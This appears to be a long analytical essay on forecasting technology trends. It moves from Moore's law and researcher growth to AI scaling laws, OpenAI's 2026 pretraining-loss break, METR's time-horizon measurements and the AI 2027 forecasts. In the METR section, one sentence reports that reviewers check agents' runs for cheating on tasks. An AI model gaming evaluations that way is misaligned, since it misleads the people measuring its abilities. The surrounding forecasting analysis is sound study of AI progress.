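*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, presents the law as a tool that Moore designed to push his engineers, sell chips and beat competitors. To keep up the pace, Intel depended on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment, and those companies had to start work years in advance. A supplier would have no customers if it was ready too early and would hold up everyone else if it was late.

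Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and then international technology roadmaps. The roadmaps listed the dimensions chips would need in each coming year and marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet in a factory. Every supplier could see which problems it had to solve and by when. The international roadmap ended in 2016, and its successor under the IEEE, an engineers' association, looks 15 years ahead.

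In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie treats Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that came true because it guided the decisions of engineers and investors. He writes that a steady pattern of technological change has momentum, but "never momentum of its own". He argues that such a pattern is an institution, like money, and lasts because people expect it to continue and have an interest in keeping it going.

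His most concrete example comes from supercomputers. For about two decades, designers broadly agreed that these machines would become roughly ten times faster every five years. The designer of one machine, the ETA10, told MacKenzie that he started by deciding it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told him to expect a fourfold gain from faster components, so he planned to get the remaining factor of 2.5 by running several processors at once. The shared forecast also kept designers from aiming higher, because a more ambitious target would have cost more and been more likely to fail. This helps explain why such curves are so smooth, since companies aiming at the same line are unlikely to end up far above or below it.

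Moore came to see his law in much the same way. He said he grew more comfortable with the name as the law became something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*). IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* compares it to economic laws, which depend partly on what is scarce or hard to make and partly on what central banks and finance ministers announce. A central bank can't increase a harvest by announcing a larger one, but if people believe its promise of 2 percent inflation, they set wages and prices accordingly, which makes that rate more likely.

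MacKenzie acknowledges this limit and notes that many widely held predictions about technology prove false. Around 2000, for example, Intel expected the clock speed of processors, the number of steps they take each second, to reach 10 gigahertz within about a decade, and it had every incentive to meet that target. Heat stopped the rise near 4 gigahertz around 2005, and even now few chips exceed 6. Belief and coordination can therefore sustain a trend only where physics allows it, as it did for smaller transistors.

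### Eighteen times as many researchers

Keeping up with Moore's law also took more and more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) divided the growth that research produces by the number of researchers. They found that each doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The research workforce therefore grew exponentially too, by 7 percent a year over about four decades, or a doubling every ten years, which the curve for chip density doesn't show.

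It is debatable whether this means ideas are getting harder to find. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, which responds to an earlier version of the paper that put the increase in researchers at 25-fold rather than 18-fold, argues that it is odd to treat exponential growth as the natural baseline. After 25 doublings, chips were over 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling therefore added over 30 million times as many transistors to a given area as the first had, with 25 times as many researchers. Measured by transistors added, each researcher had become more than a million times as productive.

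Both calculations are right, but they use different measures of progress. A forecaster who extends an exponential needs the proportional measure. If the same pattern held for another four decades, each doubling would take over 300 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of human researchers can't grow at that rate indefinitely. AI systems might do the research instead, but then the forecast for chips would depend on a forecast for AI and couldn't serve as independent evidence for the AI forecast.

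### Chips in 2025 and 2026

Whether Moore's law still holds depends on whether one counts transistors per package or per piece of silicon. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Rubin, Nvidia's AI processor for 2026, has 336 billion. That is 27 doublings in 55 years, or almost exactly one every two years. But Rubin's transistors are on two large pieces of silicon joined in one package, while Nvidia's H100 of 2022 had 80 billion on a single piece. In those four years the number per package has quadrupled, as Moore's law predicts, but the number per piece has only doubled.

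The shrinking of transistors has slowed further. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production with its 2-nanometer process at the end of 2025. TSMC says this process fits at least 15 percent more transistors into the same area than the version of its 3-nanometer process that entered production in 2023. Manufacturers now get much of their improvement from joining and stacking pieces of silicon, and AI companies get further gains from specialized designs and from buying far more chips.

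In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, fell by an average of 36 percent a year. Between the autumn of 2025 and the spring of 2026 it more than doubled, because the builders of AI data centers were buying up the supply. By Farmer and Lafond's estimates, a doubling within a year is about three standard deviations from the trend. The price rose even though factories had not become worse at making memory, which shows that price curves reflect market conditions as well as technology.

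### A trend that people keep going

Judged by the five questions, Moore's law for chips is a trend, despite its name. The claim that the costs of improving technologies follow a random walk with drift is closer to a law in Popper's sense, because it covers many cases and new ones can count against it. But it can't be used to predict which technologies will improve.

The formula for Moore's law leaves out the conditions that the trend depends on, including a growing number of researchers, customers for ever more chips, and companies willing to pay for the factories. The chip industry knew these conditions unusually well, since its roadmaps were largely lists of them. A leading factory cost about $14 billion in 2015 and costs more than $20 billion now, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still build them. Forecasts based on progress curves need only a rate, and they have passed out-of-sample tests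 that neither Kurzweil's milestones nor the population formula could pass.

Human choices about production affect the forecast in Wright's formula but not in Moore's. If governments banned the production of advanced chips, Moore's formula would still predict that the chips get cheaper every year, while Wright's would predict that their cost stays where it was on the day of the ban. Nobody would trust Moore's formula in that situation. It forecast almost as well as Wright's across 62 technologies because, in nearly all of those records, people kept producing more.

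## Scaling laws and the 2026 break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Wright's law relates a product's cost to the total amount produced, rather than to the date. Similarly, a scaling law in AI relates how well a language model predicts text to the model's size, the amount of training text and the computing power used to train it.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge quantity of text. The result is called a base model. If the model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Its pretraining loss is the average of these losses over text it has not seen, and a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a choice between about two equally likely tokens. This number of choices is called the perplexity and equals e raised to the loss, so researchers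 also call the loss log-perplexity.

*Scaling Laws*, a chapter of an online book, explains that on logarithmic scales, loss falls along a nearly straight line as model size, data or computing power grows by many orders of magnitude. Developers can therefore train a series of small models, fit the line, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

### The Chinchilla formula

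The best-known version comes from a team at DeepMind, which trained more than 400 models and published this formula in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. A and B set the size of those terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The team's estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

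DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. If N and D are both ten times larger, the second term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or 2.2, and the third by 10^0.28, or 1.9, so the loss is 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so this improvement takes a hundred times as much compute. Another hundredfold increase would lower the loss by only about half as much.

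| Parameters | Tokens | Computing power | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.85 |

The last column reflects one of several corrections to these laws. In 2020, the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra computing power on bigger models. DeepMind's team later found that model and data should grow at about the same rate. Their model Chinchilla outperformed one four times its size that had used about as much computing power. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, recovered DeepMind's data from a chart and found that the published constants fitted it badly. Those constants also implied that Chinchilla should have had several times more data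 per parameter than DeepMind gave it. Epoch AI's refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. With these numbers, the first hundredfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12.

The formula's general form still holds, but its constants apply only to a certain kind of model and data. Developers also no longer follow its ratio of data to model size. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that leading models are now trained on up to a hundred times as much data as the formula gives for their size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training.

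### From inputs to dates

A scaling law has the form Popper required of a law. Whenever developers train a model of a given kind with N parameters on D tokens, its loss will be close to L. Anyone can test this by training another model, and companies stake large sums on the result. But the formula does not include time, so to get a date from it, a forecaster has to add assumptions about how much companies will spend, how many chips and how much electricity they can buy, how much useful text they can find, and how fast their methods will improve.

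Suppose a developer's computing power grows fourfold every year and is always split optimally between model size and training data. With the 2022 constants, the part of the loss above E then shrinks by about 19 percent a year. Starting from Chinchilla, the loss falls by about 0.05 in the first year and 0.02 in the fifth. The loss curve therefore flattens even when computing power grows exponentially, and it goes flat immediately if the developer stops adding computing power.

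Better methods change the constants. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They judged the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since the loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to a factor of about 44, or a doubling of efficiency every 13 months.

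Patel and Han warn against reading too much into the split. Data quality may matter less for large models, and much research on training recipes went into keeping very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments can't measure. Others report much faster gains. The start-up Magic wrote in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computing power, for roughly half a million dollars.

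The scaling law doesn't include any of this progress, which could slow down or speed up. Patel and Han point out that the internet isn't growing fast enough to supply ever more text, so progress may stall if text written by AI is a poor substitute. But they also credit Ryan Greenblatt with noticing that improving a data set is largely a matter of trying things and measuring the results, which automated researchers might do well.

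### Thirteen models

For years, outsiders could only guess how fast the loss was falling inside the leading companies. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), partly as a basis for shared safety limits. Pachocki argued that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

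OpenAI tested 13 base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

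Two days later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper fits two straight lines to the loss, meeting at the date that best matches the data, and leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Steady growth in computing power should have made the curve flatten slightly over this period, so the break is very surprising if the inputs kept growing as before.

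The factor of seven is much less certain than the break itself. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend. Nearly all of the earlier fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that there is little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Measuring the old slope between those two models would give a number close to zero, making the ratio of the new slope to the old one enormous.

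The blog also reports two doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the loss figures for the change. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict. A total loss of 90 on a passage is 0.90 per token if the passage has 100 tokens and 0.95 if it has 95. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the early curve look too flat, but it wouldn't explain a steep fall two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artifact of measurement. According to the blog, this is unlikely, though OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small.

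### Why the loss fell faster

If the fall is real, OpenAI must have used much more computing power, found much better methods, or both. Forecasters often combine the two as effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains in efficiency. Under a scaling law, a loss curve becomes seven times steeper when effective compute grows at seven times its earlier exponential rate. Such a speedup is more plausible if OpenAI's effective compute was growing slowly before 2026. If it had been growing by 30 percent a year, it would now have to grow about sixfold a year, which is quite believable for a company with new data centers. If it had been doubling every year, it would now have to grow almost 140-fold a year, which is hard to believe.

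In a rival reading, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, thinks that information already public explains most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research in one go, and then quickly scaled up a few times with computing power it already had. gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough time for this because outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months.

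gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out. The complaint seems fair. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, has about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5, so OpenAI could already reach that level a good deal earlier by spending more. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or a little under 0.06 a year. If gw is right, this average describes the pace of the underlying research better than either of METR's two slopes.

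The more dramatic explanation is that AI systems now do enough of the research to speed it up. This is compatible with gw's explanation, since people and AI could have worked through the backlog together. But the two imply different trends in 2027. Once a backlog runs out, the decline in loss should slow towards its long-run average rate. If AI research is the main cause, the loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster, because the newer models are better researchers than those OpenAI had in February 2026.

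Kaplan, whose 2020 paper started the subject and who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Techkoll reports that, according to METR, this loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR adds that the contrast may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's account, since the company with less of a backlog had a smaller break. But some acceleration at both companies suggests there was also a common cause, such as more chips or better AI assistants. The companies measure loss on different text, so the levels aren't directly comparable.

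### Two breaks in different measures

The loss of a base model depends only on pretraining and, as Kaplan notes, not on the second stage, reinforcement learning. In that stage, developers give the model tasks and reward it for doing them well, for example for solving a problem after a long chain of written reasoning.

Pretraining loss can miss large gains in capability. GPT-4o, from May 2024, and o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, had roughly the same pretraining loss. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The scores appear to be from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's own table puts o3 slightly lower, at 147, but either score implies that OpenAI gained around 20 points in eleven months with almost no change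 in loss. The best score a year later was only about 12 points higher than o3's.

On this index, progress sped up long before 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavy reinforcement learning arrived. In another comparison by Epoch AI, three of four measures of ability accelerated. The fourth used WeirdML, a set of programming tasks in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. Progress there stayed linear, perhaps because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks.

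AI capability accelerated in 2024 while OpenAI's loss was flat, and the 2026 break in the loss had no match in the Epoch index or METR's capability index. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note on December 5. According to Techkoll, they think models also differ in how much they gain from using extra output tokens before they answer. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores even when the loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much of their progress came from lower loss and how much from better use of extra tokens.

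If so, the smooth rise in ability combined two uneven trends. OpenAI improved its models' reasoning while its pretraining stalled, and when pretraining began to improve quickly, gains from reasoning contributed less. Such a neat offset is a little suspicious, but companies do move researchers and chips to whatever is working. METR offers this only as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less than its full reports.

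The number of breaks can also change when one looks at companies separately. In a thread begun in 2024, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist observed that the 2024 speed-up in the Epoch index came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up at the time, but their rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people attributed this second break to AI helping with AI research. nostalgebraist asks why it shouldn't be the same jump from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year earlier. On this reading, each company sped up once, by a factor of two, rather than the industry speeding up twice, by a factor of four in total.

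The difficulty of predicting ability from loss also weakens Pachocki's forecast for losses of 0.68 to 0.70. He could connect a loss of 0.76 with new mathematics only after a model had produced some. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A company can use a scaling law to predict its next model's loss, but not whether that model will be able to run a research laboratory.

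### What a break does to a schedule

By December 2025, OpenAI's loss had been around 0.9 for almost three years. A forecaster who expected it to keep falling by 0.022 a year would have predicted a loss of 0.76 in 2032, but it reached that level within a year. Pessimists had made a similar mistake. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". That was a reasonable description of OpenAI's curve at the time, but the plateau ended about a year later.

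This failure is evidence against treating AI progress as a process with a fixed timetable, and that includes extending the new trend line. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate and in nearly three years at the old one. The new rate is based on a handful of models from less than a year, so extrapolating from it means using the method that failed in 2025 on less data.

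The same break may support the claim that a takeoff is coming, because a takeoff requires progress to speed up at some point. But two straight lines joined at a bend do not form a hyperbola. If AI were already improving itself in a self-reinforcing way, the second line should be getting steeper, and a few points can't show whether it is. One jump can look like continuous acceleration, as it can in ancient population figures.

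Davidson, who defended explosive growth through AI in 2021, took an earlier METR report on Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He took it as only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating up to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might still hold it back, and he concluded that such an explosion is "far from inevitable". OpenAI's loss curve supports even the first claim less directly than the Anthropic report did, because a backlog of human research could have produced the same curve.

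### A law about inputs and a trend in time

The Chinchilla formula and METR's fitted lines get nearly opposite answers to the five questions. The formula is a law, though a local one, since its constants change with the data and methods. Its conditions are explicit, and developers have repeatedly tested it by training models larger than the ones they fitted it to. It assumes that the method stays the same, so it doesn't require forecasting any discovery. METR's lines describe a trend at one company, with no account of what has to continue for the trend to hold, and the first line failed its first serious test.

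Forecasting the loss at a given date requires a third input, the rate at which methods improve. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that forecasters can estimate this rate from past years without knowing what the next improvement will be, much as Farmer and Lafond did for solar panels. Popper's objection is stronger if OpenAI's break came from one or two large ideas instead of many small ones, and OpenAI has not said which.

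N and D depend on people's choices. A company decides how large a model to train, and a government can limit how many chips the company buys. OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed flat for years partly because the company put its effort into reasoning instead of larger base models, and the scaling law was as valid in those years as in 2026.

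## METR's time-horizon curve and the AI 2027 schedule

METR measures what work AI agents can do, which nobody can tell from a model's pretraining loss. It gives agents a set of software tasks, finds out how long each task takes a human expert, and estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called the agent's 50 percent time horizon. In March 2025 METR plotted the horizons of leading models since 2019 against their release dates and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. Two weeks later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) drew on this trend for a scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

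### From tasks to a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. It then runs each agent six times on every task, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally it fits a logistic curve to the results, in essence this one:

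p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If t equals h, p is 50 percent. For p to be 80 percent, (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, so the 80 percent horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. Those figures imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 had a 66 percent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26 percent chance of completing an eight-hour one.

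The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. An AI's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length, even near its 50 percent horizon. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

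The human times also come from people who were new to the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, because someone who knew the code would often be quicker. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of valuable work. METR remarked when it first announced the trend, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that AI agents at the time couldn't reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant.

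### A faster trend, and a test that ran out of tasks

In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Much of this change came from the tasks rather than the AI. On the new collection, the horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, while the horizons of two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thought the new collection was better, which is probably right, but it acknowledged that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. It had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest.

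METR's tasks then became too easy to measure the best models precisely. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. When an agent solves nearly every task, there are very few failures from which to estimate the task length at which it would fail half the time, so small choices in the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) said that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on older ones. On May 8 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

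On November 20, METR published a larger update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

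The update also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, while nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

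### Extrapolating to a work-month

A work-month is about 167 hours. Reaching it from 12 hours takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings, so the arrival date depends on how long a doubling takes. The table starts in early February 2026 and uses METR's three doubling times from January and the historical figure of 210 days from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). It also gives the arrival dates if the true horizon in February was at either end of the confidence interval.

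| Doubling time | From 5.3 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | April 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
| 131 days | November 2027 | June 2027 | July 2026 |
| 196 days | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |
| 210 days | December 2028 | April 2028 | November 2026 |

The last column is already wrong, since the best horizon in November was about 40 hours. The earliest and latest dates in the other columns are still almost two years apart, and each comes from an exponential trend that METR's data support over some period. Starting again from 40 hours in November narrows the range. The horizon would reach a work-month around the middle of 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or at the end of that year if it doubles every 196 days.

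So if the growth stays exponential, the date is fairly near on any of these assumptions. The meaning of the milestone is less clear, because an agent with a 167-hour horizon would still fail at half of the month-long tasks in METR's collection, and those tasks are tidier than most month-long projects.

### Which curve fits

METR drew an exponential because it fitted the horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It also preferred an exponential to a logistic curve because it had seen no sign that growth was slowing. Without such a sign, any estimate of the logistic curve's ceiling would be as unreliable as Modis's was for the internet.

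Forecasts from this exponential have been too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025. Doubling every seven months from there gives eight hours by November 2026, a fifth of what METR found. Doubling every four months gives 38 hours, almost exactly what METR found. METR had noted in 2025 that growth since 2024 looked faster, but a forecaster could have chosen the faster rate only by trusting a handful of models over the six-year record.

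Cotra, who now works at METR, had this problem in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case the recent trend was the better guide, and put only a 20 percent chance on a horizon of more than about 40 hours. By March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

Epoch AI tested how well eight curve shapes predicted AI progress. It fitted each one to the data up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. For METR's measure, it used the logarithm of the time horizon, so exponential growth would appear as a straight line. A single straight line predicted poorly on METR's measure, Epoch AI's own capabilities index and a combined mathematics score. The best forecasts came from two separate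 lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. Only WeirdML, a programming test, showed no acceleration.

This result relies partly on hindsight, because Epoch AI designed the comparison knowing that reasoning models had arrived in 2024 and changed the pace, and so knew where to split the data. A forecaster in 2023 could not have drawn the second line. Several other curves that bend upwards also forecast well on each measure, so Epoch AI could establish that progress had sped up but not what form the growth takes. The size of the speed-up also depends on the method, since Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that METR's horizon began to grow only 40 percent faster, from October 2024.

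### No natural scale

A more basic objection to all of these fits is that general capability has no unit. METR measures horizons in hours, but an AI with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable in any other sense.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the longest time horizon of any Anthropic model rose from about 5 hours to about 12. That seven-hour gain is larger than the total gain from GPT-2, whose horizon was a couple of seconds, up to November 2025. But it is only a little over one doubling, compared with about 13 over that earlier period. The same progress therefore looks explosive on a chart in hours and steady on a chart in doublings. Epoch AI's index resembles the chart in doublings, but its intervals depend on assumptions about how ability turns into test scores, so it can't be used to decide which picture is right.

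Seismologists have a similar choice between magnitude and energy, and they accept both scales. An earthquake of magnitude 7 releases about 32 times as much energy as one of magnitude 6. But AI researchers don't know of a measurable quantity that plays the same role for capability as energy does for earthquakes.

The objection makes it hard to say whether AI is accelerating in general, but it weakens dated claims about a particular test less. If an agent first passes half of METR's month-long tasks in July 2027, the choice of axis doesn't change that date. Forecasters still have to choose an axis, because a straight line on one is a curve on another, and the only reason to extend the line on the logarithmic axis is that the data have been roughly straight there so far.

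The time-horizon trend lines may be less straight than they look. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may come from measuring progress by task length. But horizons have kept doubling quickly on the harder stretch since then, which suggests that the underlying progress has been real and fast.

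The slope is otherwise fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, including attempts in which the human failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time is less sensitive because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. At 131 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 changes a forecast date by about five months. The slope could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take.

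### How AI 2027 used the trend

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four others wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story with one ending in which the leading company slows down and another in which it keeps racing. They intended it as a forecast and filled it with numbers that readers could check. They also said that 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but that their medians were somewhat later. The medians are later because the possible dates extend much further after 2027 than before it. Many readers missed this distinction, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario to prevent misunderstandings.

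One of their methods for timing the scenario extended METR's 80 percent horizon until it was long enough for an AI to replace human programmers. In the accelerating version, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T months, all the later ones together can't push the total past

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

If T is four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. This is a steeper version of the hyperbola in the 1960 world population formula, because it simply assumes that doubling times shorten, instead of relying on a growing population to speed up growth.

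The forecast depends mostly on the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the 80 percent horizon starts at 15 minutes and the target is a work-year of 2,000 hours, which is 13 doublings away. Reaching it takes 30 months if doubling times shrink and 52 if they stay constant. Starting from 15 seconds instead, a horizon 60 times shorter, adds less than five months with shrinking doubling times but two years with constant ones. The blogger titotal, a physicist by training, criticized this insensitivity to the starting horizon in 2025. Because the measured horizon barely affects the forecast, it provides little evidence for it.

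There is a respectable argument for some acceleration. An AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so if AI ever gets that far, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. But this doesn't show when the acceleration starts, or that it had started by 2025. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead later conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would. Experts also disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate.

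### The forecasts since 2025

The forecasters have revised their dates several times and have also changed the milestone. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep if it had to choose between the AI and all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that the company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
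|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians later |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50 percent chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters: likely during 2027 |

These revisions followed a mix of new data and new opinions. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), METR's new tasks and three new models had persuaded Kokotajlo by April that the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered his estimate of the 80 percent horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

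By a rough calculation, changing these inputs shortens the forecast by 25 months. From an 80 percent horizon of one hour, a work-year is 11 doublings away, and three work-years are 12.6. Reaching three work-years takes 69 months at 5.5 months per doubling, while reaching one takes 44 months at 4 months per doubling. The faster doubling accounts for about 19 of the 25 months saved, and the lower requirement for the other 6. The lower requirement was based only on an experienced forecaster's impression of a product, not on a measurement.

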